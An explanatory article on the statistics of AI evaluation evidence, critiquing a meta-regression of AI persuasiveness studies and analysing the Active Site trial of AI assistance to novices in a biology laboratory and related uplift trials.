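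Hölbling and colleagues themselves warn that there are very few studies for so many parameters, and that the drop in residual heterogeneity "may therefore reflect overfitting". They are less cautious in their abstract, where they mention the small number of studies but not overfitting, and suggest that the three features are important and that testing them one at a time may understate their influence.

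### Seven papers in eighteen boxes

Three groups of AI models, two formats and three groups of topics make 18 possible kinds of experiment. Each paper stayed within one kind, so the seven papers fill seven of the 18 boxes. The numbers are AI's lead according to the joint equation:

| | Health | Politics | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.x, single message | 0.167 (vaccination messages) | −0.054 (policy messages) | −0.104 (propaganda) |
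| GPT-3.x, conversation | untested | untested | untested |
| GPT-4, single message | −0.052 (health stories) | untested | untested |
| GPT-4, conversation | untested | 0.221 (debates) | untested |
| Claude 3.x, single message | untested | untested | untested |
| Claude 3.x, conversation | untested | −0.015 (political conversations) | −0.065 (quiz) |

Seven of the effect sizes are for single messages and five are for conversations. Hölbling and colleagues gave these counts as eight and four in one passage of a preprint, but corrected them in the journal version. The estimates are the same in both versions.

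With the boxes laid out like this, we can trace each coefficient by subtraction. The GPT-3.x slope is the value for the vaccination paper minus the value for the health-story paper: 0.167 − (−0.052) = 0.219. No other pair of papers contributes to it. But these two papers differ in more than the AI model. The vaccination messages were shorter, and the participants came from a different recruitment site. They also rated how effective a message seemed, whereas readers of the health stories reported their support for a policy or their intended behaviour. Any of these differences could have produced the 0.219.

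The Claude slope is the result for the political conversations minus the result for the debates, or −0.015 − 0.221 = −0.236. The human comparison also differs, because Claude competed with campaign advertisements and GPT-4 competed with a live human opponent. If an advertisement persuades better than an ordinary person typing in a debate, Claude will seem weaker than GPT-4 even if the two are equally good.

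The intercept of 0.442 is an estimate for GPT-4 discussing health with someone, which none of the seven papers tested. It is the sum of GPT-4's lead of 0.221 in political debates and another 0.221, the amount by which GPT-3.x did better on health than on politics. The format slope, the largest and most significant in the table, compares GPT-4's measured result for health stories with this untested estimate (−0.052 − 0.442 = −0.494). Only 0.273 of that difference is the gap between GPT-4's health stories and its debates, and the rest is the topic adjustment borrowed from GPT-3.x.

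Predictions for the other empty boxes are harder to believe. The equation implies that GPT-3.x would be 0.66 standard deviations more persuasive than people in a conversation about health, and that a single political message from Claude would be 0.51 standard deviations less persuasive than one from a human. For comparison, the entire effect of one openly persuasive AI conversation in the eight-week chatbot experiment was 0.36.

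The seven papers could have contradicted the equation in only one way. The equation requires the gap between politics and other topics to be the same in the GPT-3.x messages as in the Claude conversations, and four of the papers supply those two gaps. If an analyst drops any one of those four, the equation fits the averages of the remaining six papers exactly, whatever they are. Dropping one of the other three makes it impossible to calculate all six coefficients.

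The debate paper supplies only 600 of the 17,422 participants, but the intercept, the format slope and the Claude slope each change by as much as its result does. If GPT-4's lead in the debates had been 0.1 smaller, the Claude slope would have been −0.136 and no longer significant.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to debate either GPT-4 or a person, and also varied whether the opponent had personal information about the participant. The joint equation leaves out personalisation, even though one of the seven papers randomised it.

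### How well the equation would fit pure noise

An R-squared of 82% is unimpressive for a regression with five slopes and seven points. Any regression explains some of the variance by luck, and it explains more with every added slope. If an analyst fits p slopes to n points of pure noise by ordinary regression, the average R-squared is p/(n − 1), which here is 5/6, or 83%. About two out of three such noise datasets would give an R-squared of at least 82%.

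This is only an illustration, because the published R-squared is a different measure. It is the proportional fall in the estimate of tau squared, after an allowance for chance error, and the analysis used 12 effect sizes, not seven averages. If the 12 effects were fully independent, the ordinary R-squared expected from irrelevant features would be 5/11, or 45%. But the moderators never vary within a paper, so seven is the more relevant number of points, and with seven points 82% is about what irrelevant features would achieve.

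An earlier version of the meta-analysis, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, had eight papers and an R-squared of 84%, almost the same as the later version's. This similarity is weak evidence of replication, because the two versions presumably share most of their papers, and five slopes fitted to eight points would explain 71% of the variance on average even if the data were pure noise.

R-squared is more informative when there are many data points for each fitted slope. In their 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues plotted the persuasive impact of 13 groups of AI and human persuaders against the logarithm of the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation. A single slope gave an R-squared of 0.89, whereas pure noise would have given an average of 1/12, or about 0.08. So close a fit is very unlikely to occur by chance, but it doesn't prove that claims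 cause persuasion, because the number of claims was not randomized.

### Counting papers instead of effects

The published p-values come from the normal distribution. The Knapp-Hartung test would use a t distribution with 12 − 6 = 6 degrees of freedom.

Even six is probably too many. Five of them are differences between two effects in the same paper, and these say nothing about features that are the same for both effects. Only one degree of freedom is left for differences between papers. The next table keeps the published standard errors and changes only the reference distribution:

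| Slope | Published p-value | With 6 degrees of freedom | With 1 degree of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | <0.001 | 0.012 | 0.18 |
| Other topic | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.19 |
| Politics | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.x | 0.033 | 0.077 | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.x | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.22 |

With six degrees of freedom, the GPT-3.x slope is no longer significant. With one, none of the five slopes is significant, because significance would require a slope 12.7 standard errors from zero and the furthest is 3.5. Which column is more accurate depends on how similar effects from the same paper are. Six is right if they are no more alike than effects from different papers, and the right number gets closer to one the more the effects depend on the paper's method.

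The standard errors are also doubtful. They depend on the residual tau, and fitting too many coefficients makes tau too small, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. For GPT-3.x, the numbers of participants in the two health papers and a tau of 0.05 reproduce the published standard error of about 0.10. If the features explained nothing, tau would still be 0.11, the standard error would be about 0.14, and the p-value would be about 0.13 even with the normal distribution.

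A permutation test can't make the result for format significant at the 0.05 level either. Three of the seven papers used conversations, and there are only 35 ways to assign that label to three of seven papers, so the doubled p-value can't fall below 2/35, or 0.057. Topic and AI model each have three categories, which can be assigned in 210 ways, so an overall test of either one could in principle give a p-value as low as about 0.01.

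### Ten features to choose from

Hölbling and colleagues recorded ten features of each experiment. Three are in the equation, and the other seven are the length of the message, the type of participant, personalisation, the recruitment site, the type of outcome, the exact outcome and the scale used to measure it. There are 120 ways to choose three features from ten, and an analyst also has to decide which categories to merge.

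The article describes its three moderators as predefined, so there is no reason to think that the researchers tried all 120. But other choices would have been just as defensible. Message length, for instance, separates conversations from single messages exactly as format does, and it also divides the single messages into long and short. An analyst who used length or recruitment site instead of AI model could attribute the 0.219 difference between the two health papers to that moderator. The automated meta-analysis by Taherinezhad and colleagues also found that AI's lead differed by topic, but its 20 effects came from only eight papers, so it may have the same problem.

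Searching for moderators is much safer when the data points are people. In the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 14 characteristics of the people the persuaders tried to convince, and corrected the p-values for the number of tests. Only initial agreement and knowledge of the issue remained significant. AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for people at the 75th, who had less room to move. This result is based on thousands of conversations with the same recruitment, scale and persuaders.

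### The case for the joint equation

The joint equation could still be right even though the separate tests found nothing, because separate tests can miss effects that offset each other. Suppose AI has no lead in single messages about politics, and that conversation and health topics each add 0.2 to its lead. If every conversation study is about politics and every single-message study is about health, both groups will show a lead of 0.2, and a test of format alone will find no effect. If there were also a study of single messages about politics, a joint analysis could recover both effects.

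The seven papers have this kind of imbalance. Four of the seven single-message effects were about health, but none of the conversations were. If AI does better on health, a simple comparison of formats will understate the advantage of conversation. The joint equation is better than the separate tests in this respect because it tries to separate the effect of format from the effect of topic.

The imaginary example works only because its results contain no error. If the political messages had shown zero only by chance, the equation would have given the same two effects of 0.2. To tell a real difference from chance, an analyst needs several papers in each box, but here no box has more than one.

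Hölbling and colleagues also call the analysis exploratory, and a weak finding can still justify running an experiment. After reading their article, it was reasonable to want a study of format, and other researchers had already done one.

### Randomising format within one study

The largest set of such experiments appears in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. They tested 19 AI models on 76,977 people in Britain. The procedure was much the same as in the later debater experiments, except that every persuader was an AI model. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

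Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by the same AI model. GPT-4o's message moved attitudes by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.94 points more than the message did. GPT-4.5's message moved attitudes by 6.9 points, and a conversation with it moved them 3.60 points more. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, the advantage of conversation is between 0.10 and 0.14 standard deviations.

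This agrees with the joint equation on the direction of the effect but not its size, which the equation puts at 0.494. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with no persuasion, whereas the equation concerns AI's lead over people. Conversation changes that lead by the amount AI gains from it minus the amount people gain. For the lead to rise by 0.49 while AI gains at most 0.14, human persuaders would have to become at least 0.35 worse when they can talk to someone and answer objections, which is hard to believe. The slope is more likely to be several times too large, as is common when a small analysis finds a significant result.

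The experiments also randomised several other things that a meta-regression might treat as moderators:

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a message, GPT-4o | 2.94 |
| Conversation instead of a message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 |
| Prompt to supply facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, open models | 2.32 |
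| Training on past persuasive dialogues, open models | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

None of these reaches 4 points. The smallest slope in the joint equation, 0.219, would correspond to about 5.5 to 6.6 points on the same scale.

The *Science* experiments also cast doubt on Hölbling and colleagues' explanation that personalisation produced the very large AI lead in one of the debate experiments, because no method of personalisation they tested added more than 1 point. Personalisation may have worked better in the debates, but that debate experiment had only 300 participants, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

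### Randomising the AI model

Chen and colleagues randomly assigned people to AI models from four companies. In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support for an immigration policy by 22.4 percentage points and GPT-4.1 raised it by 19.0. For the minimum wage, the figures were 15.9 and 11.7. In a second experiment with newer models, Claude again came first, with 18.7 points for Sonnet 4.5 and 15.6 for GPT-5.

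The joint equation puts Claude well behind GPT-4, but Claude was the most persuasive AI model in both experiments. The two rankings are comparable because every AI model in an experiment is measured against the same human comparison, so the model that persuades most also has the largest lead over humans. The rankings don't strictly contradict each other, since the AI models in the experiments are newer and Claude 3.x may really have been less persuasive than GPT-4. But a safety team that treated −0.236 as a lasting property of Claude would have worried least about the most persuasive AI model in both experiments.

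Even a version number can be too broad a category. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two releases of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. The two were thought to be the same size, but OpenAI had given them different post-training, the training that follows the main training run. The later release was 3.5 points more persuasive. In a meta-regression that codes both as "GPT-4.x", this difference becomes unexplained heterogeneity.

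The GPT-3.x slope also conflicts with the *Science* experiments. Across all the AI models in those experiments, ten times as much computing power in training was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion (interval 1.07 to 2.13). By the paper's estimates, GPT-4o used about 15 times as much as GPT-3.5, so it should be nearly 2 points more persuasive. But in the joint equation, the older models are more persuasive by 0.219.

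### Randomising the topic

None of these experiments assigned people to health or politics at random, so they can't test the topic slopes directly. But the debater experiments found large differences within politics. All ten issues were British policy questions, and AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. Some of that spread must be chance, but the full 6.6-point range is about 0.22 to 0.26 standard deviations, roughly as large as the equation's entire difference between politics and health. If issues differ this much within politics, one paper on vaccination and one on policy messages are not enough to show that health is a better subject for AI.

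### Why randomisation helps

Suppose paper A uses conversations and paper B uses single messages. The difference between their results is

y_A − y_B = β + (v_A − v_B) + chance error

where β is the effect of format and v_A and v_B are everything else about each paper that raises or lowers AI's lead, such as the human opponents, the outcome and the recruitment. More participants reduce the chance error but leave v_A − v_B as it is. If tau is 0.11 and all the heterogeneity is between papers, that term alone has a standard deviation of 0.16. Two papers with a million participants each could easily differ by 0.2 even if format made no difference.

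When one study randomly assigns people to one format or the other, v is the same for both and cancels. The study can also vary several features at once and use every participant for every comparison. For example, it could test every combination of format, topic, and an older or newer AI model, with human persuaders for each format and topic. If it had as many people as the seven papers combined (17,422), split evenly between AI and human persuaders, the standard error for the effect of format on AI's lead would be about 4/√17,422, or 0.03. The standard error in the joint equation is 0.14, which is probably too small.

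The design would still be useful with 4,000 people instead of 17,422. Its standard error would be about 0.06, less than half the published one. The main extra cost is recruiting human persuaders who can work in real time, but they are easier to find than experts for a laboratory trial.

### Where randomisation is not enough

Randomly assigning people to AI models shows which model is more persuasive but not why. Commercial models differ in size, data and post-training all at once, and each model is again only one data point on what makes a model persuasive. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable effect of computing power (0.32 points for a tenfold increase, interval −1.18 to 1.85). The effect was clearer when they gave open models of different sizes the same post-training. A tenfold increase then raised persuasion by 1.83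 points (interval 1.42 to 2.25).

A randomised result may also fail to transfer to other AI models. Chen and colleagues reused the exact prompt that had worked best in the *Science* experiments, which asked for facts and evidence. Compared with a plain prompt, it raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0, reversing their ranking. Reanalysing data from a study that used only one of these prompts could not have revealed the reversal.

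## Novices in a biology laboratory: one trial with few successes

Even when random assignment makes groups comparable, a trial can leave its main question open if very few people in either group succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the full account of the Active Site trial, describes such a case. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques and worked in the laboratory for 39 paid four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The trial randomly assigned 76 people to a group with the internet alone and 77 to a group that could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests.

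The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid (a warm-up), growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three were the core tasks, which together served as a safe stand-in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

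| | Successes, internet only (of 76) | Successes, internet and AI (of 77) | Risk ratio | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 5 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | 0.76 |
| Warm-up | 59 | 63 | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 | 0.33 |
| Growing cells | 42 | 53 | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 14 | 12 | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 | 0.75 |
| Producing a virus | 9 | 14 | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 | 0.19 |
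| Measuring RNA | 5 | 8 | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 | 0.29 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an advantage for AI. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value of 0.059 for growing cells.

The difference on that task did reach significance among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. Of these, 51 of 64 with AI succeeded, compared with 40 of 64 without it (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing four tasks separately, because each involves a distinct skill. Multiplying the p-value by four, the crudest adjustment, gives 0.10. Attendance could also depend on whether people had AI, so the regular attenders in the two groups may not be fully comparable.

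### How low success rates destroyed the power

The researchers had planned for far more successes. Based on pilot work, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group, or about 14 and 31 people, would complete the core sequence. At those rates, a trial with about 75 people per group would have had 90% power.

Growing cells was about as hard as the researchers had assumed, but the other tasks were harder. They expected 58.5% of the internet group to assemble DNA, but 18% did, and they expected 42% to produce a virus, but 12% did.

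The precision of a risk ratio depends mostly on the number of successes. For the core sequence, the standard error of its logarithm is

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65

With 31 and 14 successes, it would have been 0.28. At the trial's actual success rates, reaching 0.28 would take about 840 participants.

The internet group had 5 successes, so the AI group would have needed 13, about 2.6 times the internet group's rate, for a significant result. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would still have been only 73%.

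Two more successes in the AI group would also have reversed the direction of the result, moving the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

### "No significant effect" and "no effect"

The main result does not rule out that AI made a difference. The interval for the risk ratio includes both a success rate about three-quarters lower than the internet group's and one 2.6 times as high.

The absolute difference is more informative. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. That interval excludes the 21.6-point gain in the researchers' plan. Active Site is right to claim some confidence that there was no large effect, if "large" means many more successful beginners per hundred. AI could still double a small success rate, and whether that matters depends on how many people would try.

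### Pooling five tasks with a Bayesian model

After seeing how few people had completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues ran another analysis that combined all five tasks. It works much like a random-effects meta-analysis, with tasks in place of studies:

1. Each participant has a success or failure on each task, which gives 153 × 5 = 765 outcomes.
2. A logistic statistical model describes the probability of each success. In simplified form, the log odds that participant i succeeds at task k are a_k + b_k × AI_i + c_i. Here a_k sets how easy the task is, b_k is the effect of AI on that task, AI_i is 1 for people with AI and 0 for the others, and c_i is the participant's skill.
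3. The five values of b_k come from a shared normal distribution, whose mean and standard deviation the analysis estimates. This is what makes the statistical model hierarchical.
4. Every unknown quantity gets a weakly informative prior, which makes absurd values unlikely but otherwise has little influence when there are plenty of data.
5. A computer draws 4,000 sets of values that fit both the data and the priors. For each set, it predicts success rates with and without AI and divides one by the other.

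The shared distribution in the third step moves each task's estimate towards the average of all five, which is called partial pooling. Estimates that are less precise on their own move further. For example, the odds ratio for assembling DNA is 0.82 when estimated alone. If the true log odds ratios had a standard deviation of 0.3 between tasks, pooling would move this estimate to 1.17, according to a rough calculation that ignores participants' skill.

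The participant effects matter because some people are better at laboratory work than others. Active Site describes the chance of completing the core sequence as the product of the chances for its three tasks, but that is true only if success at one task is unrelated to success at another. Only people who had grown cells successfully could attempt virus production. Even allowing for this, if success at assembling DNA had been independent of success at the other tasks, about four people would have completed the sequence, but nine did. If the analysis ignored skill, it would treat five results from one talented person as if they came from five different people.

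The estimated risk ratio was 1.32 for the core sequence (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35), with a 78% probability that AI helped. It was 1.42 for a hypothetical new task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that AI helped.

Partial pooling raised the estimate for the core sequence from 0.79 to 1.32 without any new data. Only nine people completed the sequence, so the pooled estimate depends mostly on the separate tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells and producing a virus, which raises the estimate, and pooling weakens the unfavourable result for assembling DNA. Pooling is reasonable if AI helps with all five tasks to a similar degree. The 1.32 is less credible if AI was useless for assembling DNA in particular.

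Active Site's summary gives 0.69 to 2.4 as its best estimate of uplift for the average novice, in the same paragraph as the raw 5% and 7%. That range comes from the pooled analysis. The interval from the registered comparison is wider, from 0.24 to 2.62. (Its upper limit happens to equal the upper limit for a new task, but the two describe different things.)

### What the 1.42 assumes

Predicting the effect on a new task requires treating the five tasks as a random sample from a larger collection. Hong and colleagues chose them to represent one workflow, so the "typical" task is another one the same team might have chosen for the same beginners and AI models. The prediction would not be a fair guide to buying materials or setting up a laboratory, which the trial left out.

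Five tasks are also too few to show much about how the effect of AI varies. A rough check with the odds ratios, treating the tasks as independent, gives a Q of 2.3. Chance alone would give about 4, so the usual estimate of heterogeneity between tasks is zero. The prior therefore has a large influence on how much the effects can differ, and so on the upper limit of 2.62, as the priors on tau between studies did in the drug examples.

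The tasks also have very different success rates, which makes a single risk ratio hard to interpret. With an odds ratio of 1.4, a success rate of 5% would rise to about 6.9%, a risk ratio of 1.37. The same odds ratio would raise a rate of 78%, like the warm-up's, to 83%, a risk ratio of only 1.07.

Hong and colleagues write that the upper limit likely rules out effects above 2.62, but this applies to mid-2025 AI models and beginners with four hours of training in using them. They advise against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

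The biggest reason for caution is that the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing the results. They had registered a separate test for each task. Low completion rates are a legitimate reason to pool, and a sceptic might have done the same. But an analyst who turns to a second method because the first was inconclusive can also choose which version of it to use.

### Four versions of the statistical model

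Hong and colleagues compared four versions using leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well a statistical model predicts each outcome from all the others. The score is the sum of the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, so a score closer to zero is better:

| Effect of AI on each task | Allows for participants' skill? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Partially pooled | Yes | −309.0 |
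| Estimated separately | Yes | −310.8 |
| Partially pooled | No | −362.7 |
| Estimated separately | No | −364.9 |

Allowing for skill clearly improves the predictions. Over 765 outcomes, the best version assigns an average probability of about 67% to what happened, compared with 62% for the same version without participant effects.

Partial pooling improves the cross-validation score by only about 2 points, which is small compared with standard errors of about 16, although those standard errors overstate the uncertainty of a comparison on the same data. Cross-validation therefore gives good support for including participant effects but hardly any for assuming that the tasks' effects are similar, and the estimate of 1.42 depends most on that assumption.

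The four versions gave broadly similar pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks. The similarity is some reassurance about the average, but all four versions use the same 153 people, so it can't rule out that the average reflects who happened to take part.

### Further progress, but few more finishers

A yes-or-no outcome treats someone who failed at the last step the same as someone who never started. Hong and colleagues therefore split every task except the warm-up into steps and recorded how far each person got. For 21 of the 22 steps, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the comparison group. The exception was the final step of assembling DNA.

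The 22 steps depend on each other because anyone who reaches step four has also reached step three, so a small early lead carries over into later steps. It is safer to count the results as four tasks attempted by the same people, and a lead in all four by luck would not be very surprising. If the steps were independent coin flips, a lead in at least 21 of the 22 would happen by luck about once in 180,000 tries.

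The researchers allowed for this overlap within each task with ordinal regression, in which the log odds of getting past step s are

c_s + b × AI

where c_s depends on how many people get that far and b is the effect of AI. Each task has a single b for all its steps, so every participant contributes to the estimate, including those who failed early. The probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks.

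The ordinal analysis is weak because it assumes that AI helps equally at every step. In assembling DNA, the AI group was ahead until the end and then had fewer successes. If AI mainly helps people get started, the analysis will overstate how much it helps them finish. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. This is plausible, but testing it would take a longer trial.

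AI also seems to have saved time in growing cells. When people who never succeeded count as taking the whole period, the average time to success was 33 days with AI and 39 days without it. The interval for this six-day difference is 1 to 11 days. Time did not differ significantly for any other task.

### No clear sign of who benefited

Growing cells was also the only core task with enough successes for the researchers to test whether the effect of AI depended on features of the participants. They tested nonverbal reasoning (p = 0.90), previous experience of biology (p = 0.27), previous experience with AI (p = 0.12) and the number of YouTube searches (p = 0.38).

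None of the four was significant, but the intervals were wide. For each additional standard deviation of previous experience with AI, the odds ratio for AI's effect was multiplied by 0.57, with an interval from 0.28 to 1.16. The benefit could therefore have been much smaller for experienced users, or slightly larger.

The relationship between nonverbal reasoning and success was nearly the same in both groups, with odds ratios of 1.95 in the internet group and 1.84 in the AI group. It was statistically significant in the internet group (p = 0.020) but not in the AI group (p = 0.075). Concluding from this difference in significance that AI compensates for weaker reasoning would be a common mistake in reading subgroup results.

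People who used AI more did not clearly do better either, but this comparison was not randomised. Those who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a real benefit.

### Was it the people or the AI models?

The effect may have been small because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing or watching. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

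In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) offered a different explanation, after a team from SecureBio and RAND examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI models. Part of the DNA task was choosing materials, which people could do at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so laboratory skill looked like the main obstacle.

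But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and some used them. After checking the notebooks, the team concluded that only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Counting only these 29 raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21% to as much as 41%. People who chose correctly may have been more capable in general, so 41% is probably too high for the others.

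Rodriguez and colleagues blame several of these failures on bad advice from AI, and report that 2026 models no longer make some of the same mistakes. If so, the trial's results will become outdated sooner than if clumsiness were the main problem. Better advice can't replace every kind of practice, but it could prevent the errors that people made before they picked up any equipment.

### Expert forecasts as a prior

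A Bayesian analyst with so few successes might want to use expert opinion as a prior. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, make it possible to test that idea. Before the results were known, they asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many participants would complete the core sequence:

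| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Implied risk ratio | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 8 points |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points |
| All 77 forecasters, median | 12% | 27% | 2.25 | 15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 points |

The forecast for the AI group was badly wrong. At the forecast rate of 27%, about 21 of the 77 people would have been expected to succeed, and the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. The forecast for the internet group was much closer. At the forecast rate of 12%, five or fewer successes would occur about one time in ten.

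The implied ratio of 2.25 is harder to reject, because it lies inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Using the standard error of 0.65, the observed result is about 3.4 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it multiplied success by 2.25. That is modest evidence against the experts. An analyst who started with their ratio would still expect some benefit after seeing the main result, while one who started at no effect would not:

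| Prior for the risk ratio | 95% range before the trial | Estimate after the trial | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on 2.25 | 0.8 to 6.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 to 3.3 |
| Centred on 1 | 0.4 to 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 to 2.0 |

(Both priors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale.)

An expert prior would therefore have determined whether the estimate was above or below 1, and these experts had predicted the underlying rates poorly. The figure of 2.25 is also a ratio of two medians, so it may not match the ratio that a typical forecaster had in mind.

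The choice of experts matters too. Virologists made the worst predictions of the success rates, but their implied ratio of 1.3 is the closest to the pooled estimates of 1.32 and 1.42. With only 17 virologists, this could easily be chance. An analyst who uses forecasts as a prior should probably make the prior wide and show how the answer changes with a sceptical prior.

Three months later, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the result and surveyed them again, and 65 replied. The forecasters had earlier estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters gave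 a median risk of 0.7%. They evidently saw the trial as relevant to the danger, but they only about doubled their original estimate when they imagined AI making success in the laboratory five times as likely.

They now expect 7% of participants with AI to complete the core sequence if the trial is repeated in 2026, and 11% if it is repeated in 2030. If the rates were 6.6% without AI and 11% with it, a repeat of the same size would have about a one-in-four chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to 90% would take roughly 700 people per group.

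### Righetti's lessons

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, drew five lessons from it in a post for METR (2026). One is that trials need skilled staff. Another is that trials cannot keep up with product releases, since companies often have only days or weeks between training a model and planning its release. He proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the benchmarks that companies run on every model still predict anything useful.

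This works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do for a model that people have already downloaded. It would also produce evidence about benchmarks slowly. At two trials a year, it would take five years to reach the ten studies that the usual rule of thumb requires for a single moderator.

Righetti also warns that a trial may underestimate what an AI model can do, because the results also depend on how well people use it. In the AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although images could have helped the AI diagnose problems. Outside developers may also need months to build useful tools around a new model.

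For the same reason, Righetti wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Filters for dangerous biology questions probably took months to develop, so starting after an alarming result would be too late. The baseline from this trial should at least make such a result easier to recognise. A repeat trial of the same size would have about an 85% chance of detecting a gain of 15 percentage points, the example Righetti gives.

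Researchers should also start piloting trials with experts, even though experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

### Are novices the right people to study?

Some critics argue that novices are the wrong group to test. Experts know what to ask and can spot bad answers, so they will probably benefit from a better AI model first. If companies wait for beginners to succeed before they act, AI may already have been helping trained people for some time. Two past cases give this view some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees, and investigators blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a US government scientist.

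The counterargument is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a mass attack if they could. The United States would then have about 300 such people in a population of 300 million, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to be equally dangerous. This assumes that experts are no more inclined to attack than anyone else, and nobody knows whether that is true.

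Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, give another reason to study beginners. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. The Active Site trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without AI. But only 5 of the 76 completed the core sequence, so inexperience was still a serious obstacle for most beginners over eight weeks.

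Both sides have a point. Trials with experts would give an earlier warning, and trials with novices would show whether the number of capable people is about to grow sharply. Experts vary a lot in skill, but a trial could remove most of that variation from the comparison by having each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without it, in random order. However, experts who use AI first may apply what they learn from it to the second task.

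## Eleven trials of AI help with biology: can they be pooled?

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is one of a small, mixed group of studies. A literature review from May 2026 counts 11 controlled trials of whether AI helps people with biology, none of which tested experts in a laboratory. The 11 results come from nine publications, because RAND and OpenAI each recruited people with different levels of experience and the review counts each of their trials twice. The review leaves out the 527-person planning exercise by Gupta and colleagues.

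### What each trial measured

The largest effect comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study of 57 novices and eight sets of biology tasks done at a computer. It reports that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with the internet alone (interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure depends heavily on ten of the novices, who were recruited for their non-scientific backgrounds and did six of the eight sets. These ten alternated between working with and without AI, and most questions went to only two people. The other 47 could program and did the coding tasks, each either with AI or without it.

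*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make ordinary laboratory bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet, a risk ratio of 3 (95% interval about 0.45 to 20). The paper reports a total of three successes in the control group after a second attempt, but one success on each attempt makes two. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference between the groups.

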